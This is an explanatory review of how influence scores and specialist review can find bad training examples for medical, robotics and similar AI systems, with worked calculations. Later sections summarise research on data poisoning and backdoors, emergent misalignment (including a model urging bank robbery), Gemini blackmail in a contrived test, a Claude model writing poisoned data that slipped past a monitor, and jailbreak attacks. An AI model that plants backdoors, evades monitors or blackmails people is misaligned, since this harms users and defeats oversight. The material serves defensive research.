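# Expert review of the most influential training examples in safety-critical AI

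## What is audited, and why not everything can be read

Expert review of influential training examples is a way to check the data an AI model learns from. Software estimates how strongly each example affects the model's behaviour, specialists examine those with the strongest estimated effect, and developers correct, keep or remove each one before retraining the model. The method suits fields such as medicine, driving and robotics because their training sets can run to hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, a bad example can lead to an injury, and the people who can recognise one are few and busy.

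Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer its clinicians' questions. It fine-tunes a general language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set, in this case 100,000 questions with written answers. Some of the answers are wrong in ways that only a clinician would notice. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives an example of such an error from MEDEC, a public collection of clinical texts. A sentence reports a diagnosis of aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) after an examination that found a double apical impulse (a doubled beat over the tip of the heart). The right diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickening of the heart muscle). Both diseases are real and the sentence reads well, so a layperson would miss the error. A cardiologist would notice it, but at five minutes an answer, one cardiologist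 would need about four years of full-time reading to check the whole set.

### Three kinds of training example

The simplest kind of training example is an input with a label, such as a chest X-ray labeled as showing fluid in the lungs. The reviewer compares the label with the image.

A fine-tuning answer is a question together with the response the model should learn to give, and it can go wrong in many more ways. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) had physicians score medical answers and the attached reasoning on five scales from 0 to 2. Only 0.44% of items scored zero for medical accuracy, but about 94% got the middle mark for the structure of their reasoning, and about as many did for completeness. Text written by doctors can also contain errors. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) annotated 100 summaries that doctors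 had written for patients and found "hallucinations", statements that the underlying notes do not support.

A preference pair holds two answers to the same request and a mark for the one judged better. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) used training on such pairs to bring a model's heart-failure nursing notes closer to the way experts write them. The mark may be the only fault in a pair. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found many pairs in the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, in which the request is harmful and the mark favours the answer that complies over the one that refuses.

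Any of these can feed a safety-critical use, one in which a wrong output can injure or kill a person before anybody catches it. The nearest thing to an official list is the set of high-risk areas in the European Union's AI Act, which Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) used to choose whom to interview for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*. That list is broader because it includes employment and law enforcement, where a bad decision can ruin someone's life without physically injuring them. Whether a system is safety-critical depends more on how it is used than on the model, so a system that drafts appointment letters becomes safety-critical when a nurse asks it about an insulin dose.

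### Wrong, harmful, unusual, influential

Talk of "bad data" tends to run four properties together, and an audit that confuses them will throw out the wrong things.

An example is wrong when it does not fit the facts, as with the aortic stenosis above. It is harmful when learning from it makes the model more likely to hurt someone. Many errors are not harmful. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a medical oncologist rereading 78 model answers that an automatic grader had marked incorrect. The oncologist judged 15 of them correct, 15 to contain clinically insignificant errors, and 48 to contain errors that mattered. These were model outputs, not training examples, but a reviewer of training data has to make the same distinctions. An example can also be harmful without being wrong. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the compliant answer may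 be accurate in every detail, and that accuracy makes it more harmful.

Some influential examples are simply unusual. To find wrong labels, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranked images of handwritten digits by self-influence, which is an example's effect on the model's error on that same example. Mislabelled examples and outliers both tend to score high, and many of the digits the ranking picked out were ambiguous or badly distorted. For the hospital, the equivalent is an accurate record of a rare disease, which may be the only one of its kind in the training data.

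A training example is influential if giving it more or less weight in training changes some chosen behaviour of the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an example's influence can differ from how harmful the example itself is. The researchers fine-tuned language models on thousands of pieces of bad advice about careers, cars and education. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the subject of the bad examples. Although every example was bad, the effect of removing a fifth of them depended on which fifth the researchers removed. A model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, as judged by an AI. The rate dropped to about 40% without the most influential fifth and rose to almost 55% without the least influential fifth. Removing the fifth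 that a harm classifier rated worst made no significant difference.

Training examples with low influence can still be unsafe, though. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only the least influential 5% of the bad advice, they still got misaligned answers about 20% of the time. They also found that the most influential examples differ from one model family to another. An example's influence depends on the model and the behaviour being studied, unlike an error such as a wrong diagnosis, which is wrong for every model.

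The remaining case, an influential example that is correct, causes the most trouble in practice. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, created such a case deliberately. They had records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals and a model that predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had been readmitted. A model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test data. When they scored every training record's influence on one of those errors, the records of the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

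A paediatrician who checked those four records against the charts would have found nothing to correct. Deleting the three that pushed the model towards its error would have left it with a single child to learn from. The error came from the 20 records that were missing. High influence can also be a sign that the model is working well. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), the training example that most supported a reading of fluid in the lungs carried a question about a different finding, but its report described congested lung vessels, which is closely related evidence.

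### Where the proposal comes from

Koh and Liang's paper is also the usual starting point for using influence to direct experts. They observed that in many applications nobody can review all of the training data by hand, even where an expert would recognise a wrong label on sight, and they proposed that experts look first at the examples with the most influence on the model. They tested this on spam e-mail with a simulated inspector.

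Koh and Liang were not quite the first. Statisticians had measured the influence of single data points on a regression since the 1970s, and in November 2016 Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *Influence Sketching*, had put the measure to the same use at Cylance, a computer security company. Koh and Liang cite that work and add a way to estimate influence in neural networks. The Cylance team had the same problem as the hospital. An automatic system had labelled each of its 2.3 million program files clean or malicious, and there are too few professional analysts to take every new program apart.

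Wojnowicz and colleagues treated a file's influence as the product of its distance from the bulk of the other files and how badly the model fits it. An odd file that the model fits well therefore has little influence. The model's predictions contradicted the "clean" labels of 1,780 files, only 133 of which were in the top 1% by influence. The team examined the ten most influential of the 1,780 by hand. Eight were suspect or plainly malicious, including a bulk mailer that ran on hijacked computers and a video editor carrying a worm. The other two, an encryption installer and a printer driver, were legitimate and correctly labeled.

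Eight out of ten is striking, but nobody read ten disputed files of low influence for comparison, so the disagreement between model and label may partly explain the result. The team reports a thirteenfold saving in labour, but this means leaving 1,647 disputed files unread.

The same study also shows why a person needs to review the files. Deleting about 10% of them at random lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.47% to 99.45%, while deleting the same number from the top of the influence ranking lowered it to 90.24%. The test labels came from the same fallible system as the training labels, which may exaggerate the drop, but a developer who deletes files by rank alone clearly removes much of the data the model needs.

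How literally should one take the claim that nobody can read everything? Ding and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, come close to refuting it. In two months 160 paid physicians worked through 362,130 candidate medical questions with answers and reasoning, more than three times the imaginary hospital's set. That comes to some 2,260 items per physician even if each item had only one reader, and the team required two clinicians to approve everything it kept. (The totals in the paper do not quite reconcile: it retains 311,088 items and then counts 3% of the retained items as removed.)

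Whether every example can be read therefore usually depends on the budget. Few hospitals can enlist 160 physicians, and fewer still can do so again each time the data change. For the largest training sets, reading everything is impossible. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) puts the training set of a leading general model at around 100 billion examples. Even the Shanghai team reserved its closest review, by an expert panel, for the 6.4% of questions that a second AI model failed in all five attempts. This selected questions by how hard they were for a model, without considering their influence.

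### The steps in order

For the hospital, the whole process would run as follows.

1. Filter. Rules, classifiers or AI judges discard duplicates, garbled text and obviously unsafe answers, and no person decides the individual case.
2. Score. The developers pick a target set, the test cases or unwanted outputs that worry them, such as wrong drug doses. They then compute an influence score for every example still in the set: an estimate of how much the behaviour in question would shift if that example counted for more or less.
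3. Select. The review budget, perhaps 2,000 expert judgements, fixes how many examples anyone will read, and the developers decide which ones and which specialist gets each.
4. Review. Clinicians judge the examples one at a time, preferably blind, without seeing the existing label, the score or a colleague's opinion. An adjudication procedure settles their disagreements.
5. Act. The developers correct the example, keep it or remove it. For a case like the four children they keep it and go looking for the data that are missing.
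6. Retrain. They train the model again on the revised set and test whether the unwanted behaviour has receded without damage elsewhere.

If the hospital moves to another base model, it should recompute the scores from step two, because the ranking may change. A cardiologist's finding in step four that an answer names the wrong disease still holds.

Fine-tuning sets are the natural place to begin. In mid-2024, Cheng and colleagues judged influence scoring already plausible for fine-tuned models, but nobody had yet applied the efficient methods to the largest general models. They estimated that the compressed records needed to score 60 billion examples would take up about a petabyte of storage. At the same rate, the records for the hospital's 100,000 examples would take up less than two gigabytes.

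### How far anyone does this

No organisation appears to have published an account of running all six steps in a safety-critical deployment. This conclusion is firmer for medicine than for driving or aviation, where companies may do something similar without publishing it. The published work tests single steps, or combines several but leaves out either the influence scores or the specialists.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) covers the most steps, from flagging training examples to retraining the model, but it is also the smallest study. It started from 200 training pairs meant to teach a model which requests to refuse. One rater compared the content of each flagged pair with the internal features of the model that the pair had influenced most. A second rater audited the same pairs, and the researchers removed the ones judged bad and fine-tuned the model again. The two raters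 agreed only moderately (0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper presents this as a preliminary application, and the setting was not clinical.

Medical projects have expert reviewers but no influence scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used five copies of an AI auditor to check 1,047 test questions that ask for a clinical score. At least four of the five found fault with the official answer in 279 cases (26.6%). Physicians then adjudicated, and the researchers tested corrected labels in training. In the study of patient summaries, fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 on data free of hallucinations cut its unsupported statements from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, so cleaning by clinicians can help even without ranking. Ding and colleagues trained a model on material their physicians had approved,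 but they tested it on reconstructed cases, not in a working clinic.

Other projects compute influence scores but have no specialists review the examples. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) searched for wrong chest X-ray labels that the researchers had planted, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies influence functions to the data that robots learn from. In *Machine learning models in healthcare*, Beger and Li present influence-based data selection as a research collaboration of the device maker GE HealthCare. An algorithm trims the data, they describe no review by clinicians, and they call for further research before medical use. Seekr sells a tool that, according to its product documentation page *Training data attribution*, traces a fine-tuned model's answer back to particular question-answer pairs and grades the influence of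 each as high, medium or low.

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten interviews from the summer of 2023 with people who might use such tools. Five worked in health care and one developed autonomous vehicles. None of the ten had heard of training data attribution, the field to which influence scores belong. The vehicle developer thought it might save time by pointing to faulty data. A doctor in Switzerland was also curious about training data but called looking at it a luxury because it takes time.

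## What automated filters miss and what they wrongly discard

The automated filters that make the first pass are quick and cheap to run, and they remove a lot of bad data. They also miss some bad examples and discard some good ones, and how much an expert could add depends on which errors they make.

### How a filter decides

The crudest filters are keyword and length rules. The hospital might discard every answer that contains an insult, or every answer shorter than ten words. Anyone can check what such a rule does, but it ignores meaning. A rule that discards every answer containing the word "overdose" would remove the instructions for treating one.

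A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of wanted and unwanted material. It scores each new example, and the developers discard everything beyond a cut-off. The classifier can handle wording that no rule covers, but it recognises only what resembles its training material. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) points out that this kind of filtering therefore fails when the source of a bad behaviour is not visible in the content.

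Automated filters often apply a confidence threshold to image and sensor data. Software labels each picture, scores how certain the label is, and discards the picture if the score is too low. The score reflects how hard the picture was for the software to label, not how much a model could learn from it, so the filter may discard hard pictures that the model needs.

An AI judge is a language model that receives an example together with written instructions for grading it. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to rate pairs of questions and answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and dropped every pair that fell short of a perfect 10. A judge can hardly be stricter than that. It still removed only about 71% of the pairs that human readers had marked as ill-formed. Over the whole collection it cut 2,694 pairs to 1,867, a loss of 31%, which presumably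 included some sound ones. (These were test questions, but developers filter training questions in the same way.)

What an automated filter catches depends heavily on its instructions. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with a safety scale from 0 to 5. Mild medical advice without a disclaimer or a professional's endorsement rates a 2, and detailed medical advice that could lead to harm rates a 4. No level explicitly covers whether the advice is correct. On the hospital's data, this scale would mark down a correct answer for lacking a disclaimer, and it might well pass the mistaken diagnosis of aortic stenosis, which reads like any other clinical sentence. The scale is meant for text of every kind, and a hospital would have to adapt it before using it.

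The instructions can also cover the consequences of training on an example. The judge in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) assesses whether an example would contribute to emergent misalignment if a model learned from many examples like it. An influence score estimates something similar, but the judge uses only the text, not the model's internals.

### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Developers train most language models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can partly undo this even when the new data contain nothing dangerous. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson picked 100 harmless examples for their effect on a model and fine-tuned the model on those alone. Over 70% of attempts to get harmful answers from it then succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples drawn at random. The chosen examples were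 disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions.

Reddy and colleagues, most of them at the data company DatologyAI, looked for such examples in a training set of realistic size, the public collection Tulu 3, which has 939,343 fine-tuning examples. For each example, they computed a gradient, which describes how training on that example would change a model's internal numbers, and measured how closely it matched the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from another public collection. They removed the 20% that matched best, named the remainder SafeTulu, and fine-tuned several models on it. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on all of Tulu 3, on Tulu 3 without a random 20%, and on Tulu 3 without the 20% that an AI judge rated worst.

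They then attacked the models. The main attack adds a string of characters to a harmful request and automatically adjusts the string to make the model as likely as possible to comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | AI judge's 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
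| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

On the three small models, filtering with the judge barely helped, while the gradient ranking helped every time. A second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns of ordinary conversation, also succeeded least often against SafeTulu, though the gaps on the three small models were smaller. Against Qwen, it succeeded 43.0% of the time with all of Tulu 3, 39.7% after filtering with the judge and 36.3% with SafeTulu. Gradient-based filtering does not always help. When Reddy and colleagues applied the method of He, Xia and Henderson to the same data, the first attack succeeded 49.0% of the time on Olmo, no better than with no filter.

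The comparison is less damning for AI judges than it looks, because 20% was a bad amount for the judge to remove. Reddy and colleagues also tested other amounts on the small Llama model. When the judge removed 10%, attack success fell from 38.0% to 35.0%, close to the 33.7% that the gradient ranking achieved with the same amount. When the judge removed 20% and 40%, attack success was 39.0% and 43.0%, both worse than no filtering. The gradient ranking lowered attack success further at 20%, to 30.3%, but its gains disappeared at 40%.

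The removal rates suggest why the judge did so badly when removing 20% of the data. It took almost the same share, between 15.4% and 15.7%, from seven different parts of Tulu 3, among them maths, programming, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues take the uniform rates in the maths data as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that they made the judge fill a quota and broke ties at random. If the judge gave nearly everything in those seven parts a perfect 0, then only about 5% of the whole collection scored above 0, and nearly three quarters of the removed examples were chosen by chance. This would also explain why its results on Llama were so close to those of random removal. On this reading, the judge flagged few examples and ran out long before filling the quota, and it still missed whatever the gradient ranking found.

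The study has other limits for a hospital. The models kept most of their general ability, but the three small ones had little medical knowledge to lose, since they scored between 19% and 28% on a set of medical exam questions, not far from guessing. The larger Llama model, which scored 45.1% with all of Tulu 3 and 45.9% with SafeTulu, is more informative. On that model, SafeTulu's advantage over the judge was only 1.7 percentage points against the first attack but 5.6 points against the second.

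Harmless data also erode safety more in some models than in others. *DataShield* (2026) took samples of 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two older instruction sets. Fine-tuning on the full Alpaca sample left Llama 3 about as safe as before but severely weakened Qwen 2.5's safety. Automatically removing the riskiest 20% of examples made attacks less successful, but some models remained much less safe than before any fine-tuning. A hospital therefore cannot assume that another developer's list of harmless-looking bad examples fits its own model.

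### Errors that read well

A filter that looks for alarming content will catch an answer that tells patients never to see a doctor, but it is more likely to miss a subtle error. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, provides the best evidence that subtle errors are no less damaging. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. The obviously incorrect answers were often cartoonish, while the subtly incorrect ones contained more technical detail and were much less conspicuous.

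The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked every copy the same 44 questions, on subjects ranging from health to what it would do as ruler of the world. The models trained on correct answers stayed well behaved, but both kinds of wrong answer caused emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. On average, the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones.

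The slightly higher rate of misalignment from subtle errors may come from the scoring. Models trained on cartoonish errors more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the grading rules counted as incoherent rather than misaligned, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new ones. It is safer to conclude that subtle errors were about as bad as obvious ones. A filter that removed all the cartoonish advice but kept the plausible advice would therefore miss material that is about as harmful.

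Wang and colleagues did not run a filter over their data, though, so they did not measure how many subtle errors one would miss. They also had a language model write the errors deliberately, and every answer in a bad set was wrong, whereas most answers in a hospital's set would be right. They found that the misalignment depends on the proportion of incorrect data, and that human-written data caused broad misalignment only in special circumstances, such as when the model was already slightly misaligned. So a few honest mistakes by doctors are unlikely to make a medical model broadly misaligned.

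Faulty answers that a filter misses can still teach a model the wrong diagnosis, and repairing the model's general behaviour would not necessarily correct it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, which completely suppressed the misalignment. That result gives no reason to think that 200 unrelated examples would also correct a false belief about heart murmurs. To correct that belief, someone has to find the faulty answer behind it.

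### Rare cases that do not survive the filter

Gritt Robotics runs robots on solar-construction sites, among workers who may be kneeling behind a pile of material or working underneath a panel. A robot that fails to detect a kneeling worker could hit them. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examines how the company's data pipeline handles examples of such workers.

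Software marked about 7,000 candidate people in site images and estimated the positions of their joints. A filter kept those with a detection confidence of at least 0.5 and an average uncertainty in joint position of at most 150 millimetres. After the pipeline also removed near-duplicates, 3,762 people remained. Only 84 (2.2%) were kneeling, squatting or bent double.

Few kneeling workers remain in the filtered data, either because workers seldom kneel or because the filter discards those who do, and we cannot tell which from the remaining data. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the rejected people into poses by their estimated joints, and kneeling seemed unusually common. They then realized this was poor evidence, because the filter had rejected most of those people for having unreliable joint estimates. When the researchers added similar noise to poses they trusted, about as many were labelled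 as kneeling or bent as among the rejected people.

So they set that check aside and used four other clues. For each clue, they divided the share of people in low poses who passed the filter by the share of other people who passed. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. The shape of the box around each person gave 0.26, an image classifier gave 0.50, and the vertical extent of the estimated skeleton gave 0.43 to 0.47. Sorting the poses again, using the surrounding scene to determine which way was upright, gave 0.66.

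Nobody checked the rejected images by hand, and this is the main weakness of the audit. A wide, short box may contain a kneeling worker or a standing one half hidden by a panel. The image classifier did well on recordings it had not been trained on, but its accuracy on rejected images, which are harder to make out, is unknown. All four clues could be wrong about the same blurred or hidden figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size could be anything from a modest loss to three quarters of the low poses that should have passed. The audit also leaves out workers whom the detection software never found.

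The requirement on joint uncertainty caused most of the wrongful discards, and a robot that only needs to find people doesn't need joint positions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend judging each label by its own standard, so that a doubtful pose estimate is discarded but a good box around the worker is kept. They have not yet tested this end to end.

The researchers did test whether low poses are hard for a detector. In 200 simulated scenes, they compared the same human figures standing upright and in poses from the library, and the detector found about 17 percentage points fewer of the figures in the library poses. This is only partly because a crouching figure takes up less of the picture. Among 130 figures that were neither crowded nor cut off, the gap was 29 points, and it was still 18 after the researchers shrank the standing figures to the same height. The simulation shows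 that the filter probably discards the people a detector most needs examples of. It does not show that the filter caused the misses, because the detector had learned from a small public dataset, not from Gritt's filtered images.

The same thing can happen unnoticed in a hospital. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 answers concern rare diseases, and the filter keeps 90% of the other answers but only 45% of these because their vocabulary is unusual. Rare diseases then fall from 1% of the set to 0.5%, and a developer who looks only at the filtered data will conclude that they hardly ever come up.

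Influence scores cannot recover good examples that a filter deleted at the start, because developers compute the scores only for examples still in the training set. Experts who later review the ranked examples therefore never see the deleted ones. In Koh and Liang's experiment with diabetic patients, the 20 deleted records had no rank.

### Planted examples

The data errors discussed so far were accidental. In data poisoning, somebody deliberately plants training examples to change what the model does, and only a small number are needed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, reports experiments on language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to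 install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the size of the hospital's set, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. The backdoor in the largest experiments only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. Continued training on clean data weakened the backdoors somewhat.

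Developers usually judge a filter by the percentage of bad data it catches. This standard is too lenient against an attacker who needs a fixed number of documents to get through. If the attacker needed 250 and the filter caught 90% of planted documents, the attacker would have to plant 2,500. That is more work, but 2,500 documents are still a tiny part of a large training set.

Alber and colleagues (2025), whose work is summarised in the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, and harmful answers to adversarial questions rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have detected the harm. Alber and colleagues also built an automatic defence that checks a model's answers against a database of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9%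 of the unsafe answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. However, the defence screens only the model's answers and leaves the planted text in the training data.

An attacker who can practise against a filter is harder to stop. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, given enough attempts, a Claude model wrote training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misaligned.

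### Would experts do better?

The method that beat the AI judge in the SafeTulu study was also software, and no person read an example before the software removed it. The study therefore doesn't support having qualified people take over where filters fail. The software scored all 939,343 examples in 61 minutes on eight graphics processors. If a hospital mainly worries that fine-tuning will make its model easier to trick, running such software seems a better use of money than hiring a panel of physicians.

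Physicians might even have undone the gain, because the gradient ranking removed examples that a sensible reviewer would keep. These included a greeting in reply to "hi", a word problem about a cherry tree, a failed attempt to load a programming library, and, most notably, a plain refusal to help with trading illegal pornography. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers, which are not always short, may strengthen a general tendency to comply, but they stress that the pattern is only suggestive. A reviewer judging one example at a time could not be expected to notice it.

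Filters succeed more often than a list of their failures suggests, especially when the harm or fault is visible in the example itself. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025) as showing that a model trained on filtered data resists later tampering, which few other safeguards achieve. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), an AI judge discarded recordings in which a web-browsing agent had failed at its task. A model trained on the 2,322 recordings that passed completed 41.5% of its test tasks, while one trained on all 2,999 completed 37.0%. Paulo and colleagues found advantages in influence scores, but they also conclude that a harmfulness score based on the text alone can pick out consequential examples.

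The judges in these experiments were also modest models. Reddy and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, and the judge in *DKL* dates from 2024. Stronger models know far more medicine. The AI auditors in the study of clinical test questions described earlier could already find faults for physicians to adjudicate. A better judge would probably catch many of the fluent errors that a weak one passes, and there will be fewer errors that only a cardiologist can find. Better medical knowledge would not help with the greeting or the cherry tree, because neither contains a medical error.

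Removing training examples may often do little, whoever selects them. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to rid an open language model of various habits, such as overusing bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. They applied many of the standard attribution methods, removed the examples these identified as responsible, and trained the model again. Most of the habits barely changed; refusal was the exception. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly reports that, for a model trained to use software tools, filtering harmful actions out of the training data did not remove the misalignment.

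*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigates the cause of the same problem at Google DeepMind. In fine-tuning, a model often learns from answers written by another model, the teacher. Two unwanted behaviours of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from its teacher. For certain small groups of questions, dropping the questions from the training set did not remove the behaviour, but keeping them and having a different teacher answer them did. Engels and Nanda still do not know which features of the data transmit the behaviour.

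If that holds more widely, a reviewer who can only vote to delete examples has little effect on the model, and one who writes better answers may have more. But Engels and Nanda replaced one model's answers with another's, and it is untested whether a physician's rewritten answers would work as well. Rewriting also takes much longer than voting.

Specialists also have to agree with one another before their judgement is worth more than a filter's. The two raters who examined flagged training pairs for *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* agreed only moderately. None of Reddy et al., Wang et al. and Agarwal et al. gave the same examples to both a filter and a panel of specialists, which would settle whether the specialists judge better.

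For now, the case for experts is strongest where the verdict depends on facts about the world, such as whether the diagnosis fits the examination or whether the blurred shape behind the panel is a kneeling worker. It is weakest where the harm comes from how a model generalises. This is a reason to show experts some of what the filter rejected as well as what it kept, and Agarwal and colleagues also want labels checked on samples of both. Doing so would take few expert judgements. If the hospital set aside 200 of its 2,000 expert judgements for a random sample of rejected answers, and clinicians found 20 of them sound, it could estimate that about 10% of the filter's rejections are wrong, give or take four percentage points. That sample might include no answers about rare diseases, so the hospital would need to draw some of the 200 separately from those answers.

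## How an influence score is calculated

Once the filters have run, the developers score every example that remains. They could measure one example's effect directly by deleting it, training the model again and comparing the two versions. Doing this for each of the hospital's 100,000 answers would take 100,000 training runs. An influence score estimates the result of that comparison using the model the hospital already has.

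### From slopes to a score

The calculation starts from the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on one example. A language model's loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to minimize the average loss over the training set.

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. The Hessian is a table of curvatures, the rates at which each slope changes as the parameters change. A single example can move the parameters a long way where the average training loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves sharply, because a larger move would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

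Koh and Liang take the score from a classic result in statistics. Suppose the developers give one example slightly more weight in training. At the old best fit, the slopes of the training loss cancelled out, and the extra weight upsets that balance by an amount proportional to the example's gradient. The parameters then shift until the slopes balance again. With one parameter, the shift is the imbalance divided by the curvature, with a minus sign because training moves downhill. With many parameters, multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian takes the place of dividing. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the target loss, which is the loss on the test case that worries the developers, gives the change in that loss. For each unit of extra weight, the result is:

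influence = −(gradient of the target loss) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the example's loss)

A positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the target loss, and a negative score means that it lowers the loss. In a set of n examples, each has a weight of 1/n, so the predicted effect of removing one on the target loss is its score times −1/n.

The sign of an influence score can mean different things in different software. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the opposite convention, in which examples with positive scores reduce the loss. A developer who mixes up the two conventions will send the experts the most helpful examples instead of the most damaging ones.

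### A case worked by hand

The simplest model is a single number fitted to a few measurements, here 1, 1, 1 and 5. The loss on each measurement is half the squared difference between it and the fitted number, so the best fit is the average, 2. The target is a new measurement of 1, on which the model's loss is 0.5.

With this loss, each gradient is the fit minus the measurement. The target's gradient is 2 − 1 = 1, and the gradient of the point 5 is 2 − 5 = −3. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the inverse Hessian is 1. The score of the point 5 is therefore −(1 × 1 × −3) = 3. It is positive because the 5 pulls the fit away from the target. Each of the three 1s scores −(1 × 1 × 1) = −1, so they help.

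Removing the 5 takes away a quarter of the total weight, so the formula predicts that the target loss will change by 3 × −0.25 = −0.75. The actual change is −0.5, because the average of the remaining points is 1, which matches the target, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.

The prediction is 50% too large, and it is impossible because it implies a loss of −0.25, while half a square can't be negative. The formula is a linear approximation. It extends the slope at the current fit in a straight line, but the real loss flattens out as the fit approaches the target. A second error partly offsets this one. The formula gives a new fit of 1.25 instead of the correct 1, because it doesn't account for the fit moving more easily with three points than with four.

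The formula is more accurate for smaller changes. If we halve the weight of the 5, it predicts −0.375 and the true change is about −0.337. If we reduce the weight by 1%, the prediction and the true change agree to within about a tenth of a percent. In a set of 100,000 examples, one example usually has so little weight that a straight-line estimate is accurate enough.

The usual methods assume that the effect of removing a group of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson*, a guide to software of the same name from the research group EleutherAI. Under that assumption, removing two of the 1s in the small example would raise the target loss by 0.5. The loss actually rises by 1.5, because each 1 matters more once the other is gone.

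### Self-influence and the choice of target

The formula also applies when the target is the training example itself rather than a new case, and the result is the example's self-influence. The table gives the scores of the same four points for two targets, measurements of 1 and 5.

| Training point | Gradient | Score if the target is 1 | Score if the target is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
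| The 5 | −3 | 3 | −9 |

The self-influence of each 1 is −1 and that of the 5 is −9. These scores are always negative under this convention because giving an example more weight improves the model's fit to it, so developers rank the scores by size alone. The 5 stands out because the model can't predict it from the other points. Garima and colleagues similarly explain that mislabelled examples rank high because they are outliers, and the model can reduce its error on a wrong label only by learning from that example itself.

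Self-influence cannot distinguish a typing error from a correct measurement of an unusual patient, and it can also miss a mistake that occurs often. If the measurements were 1, 1, 5 and 5, the fit would be 3 and all four points would have a self-influence of −4, even if both 5s were errors. Similarly, a wrong dose copied from one template into hundreds of answers might not stand out.

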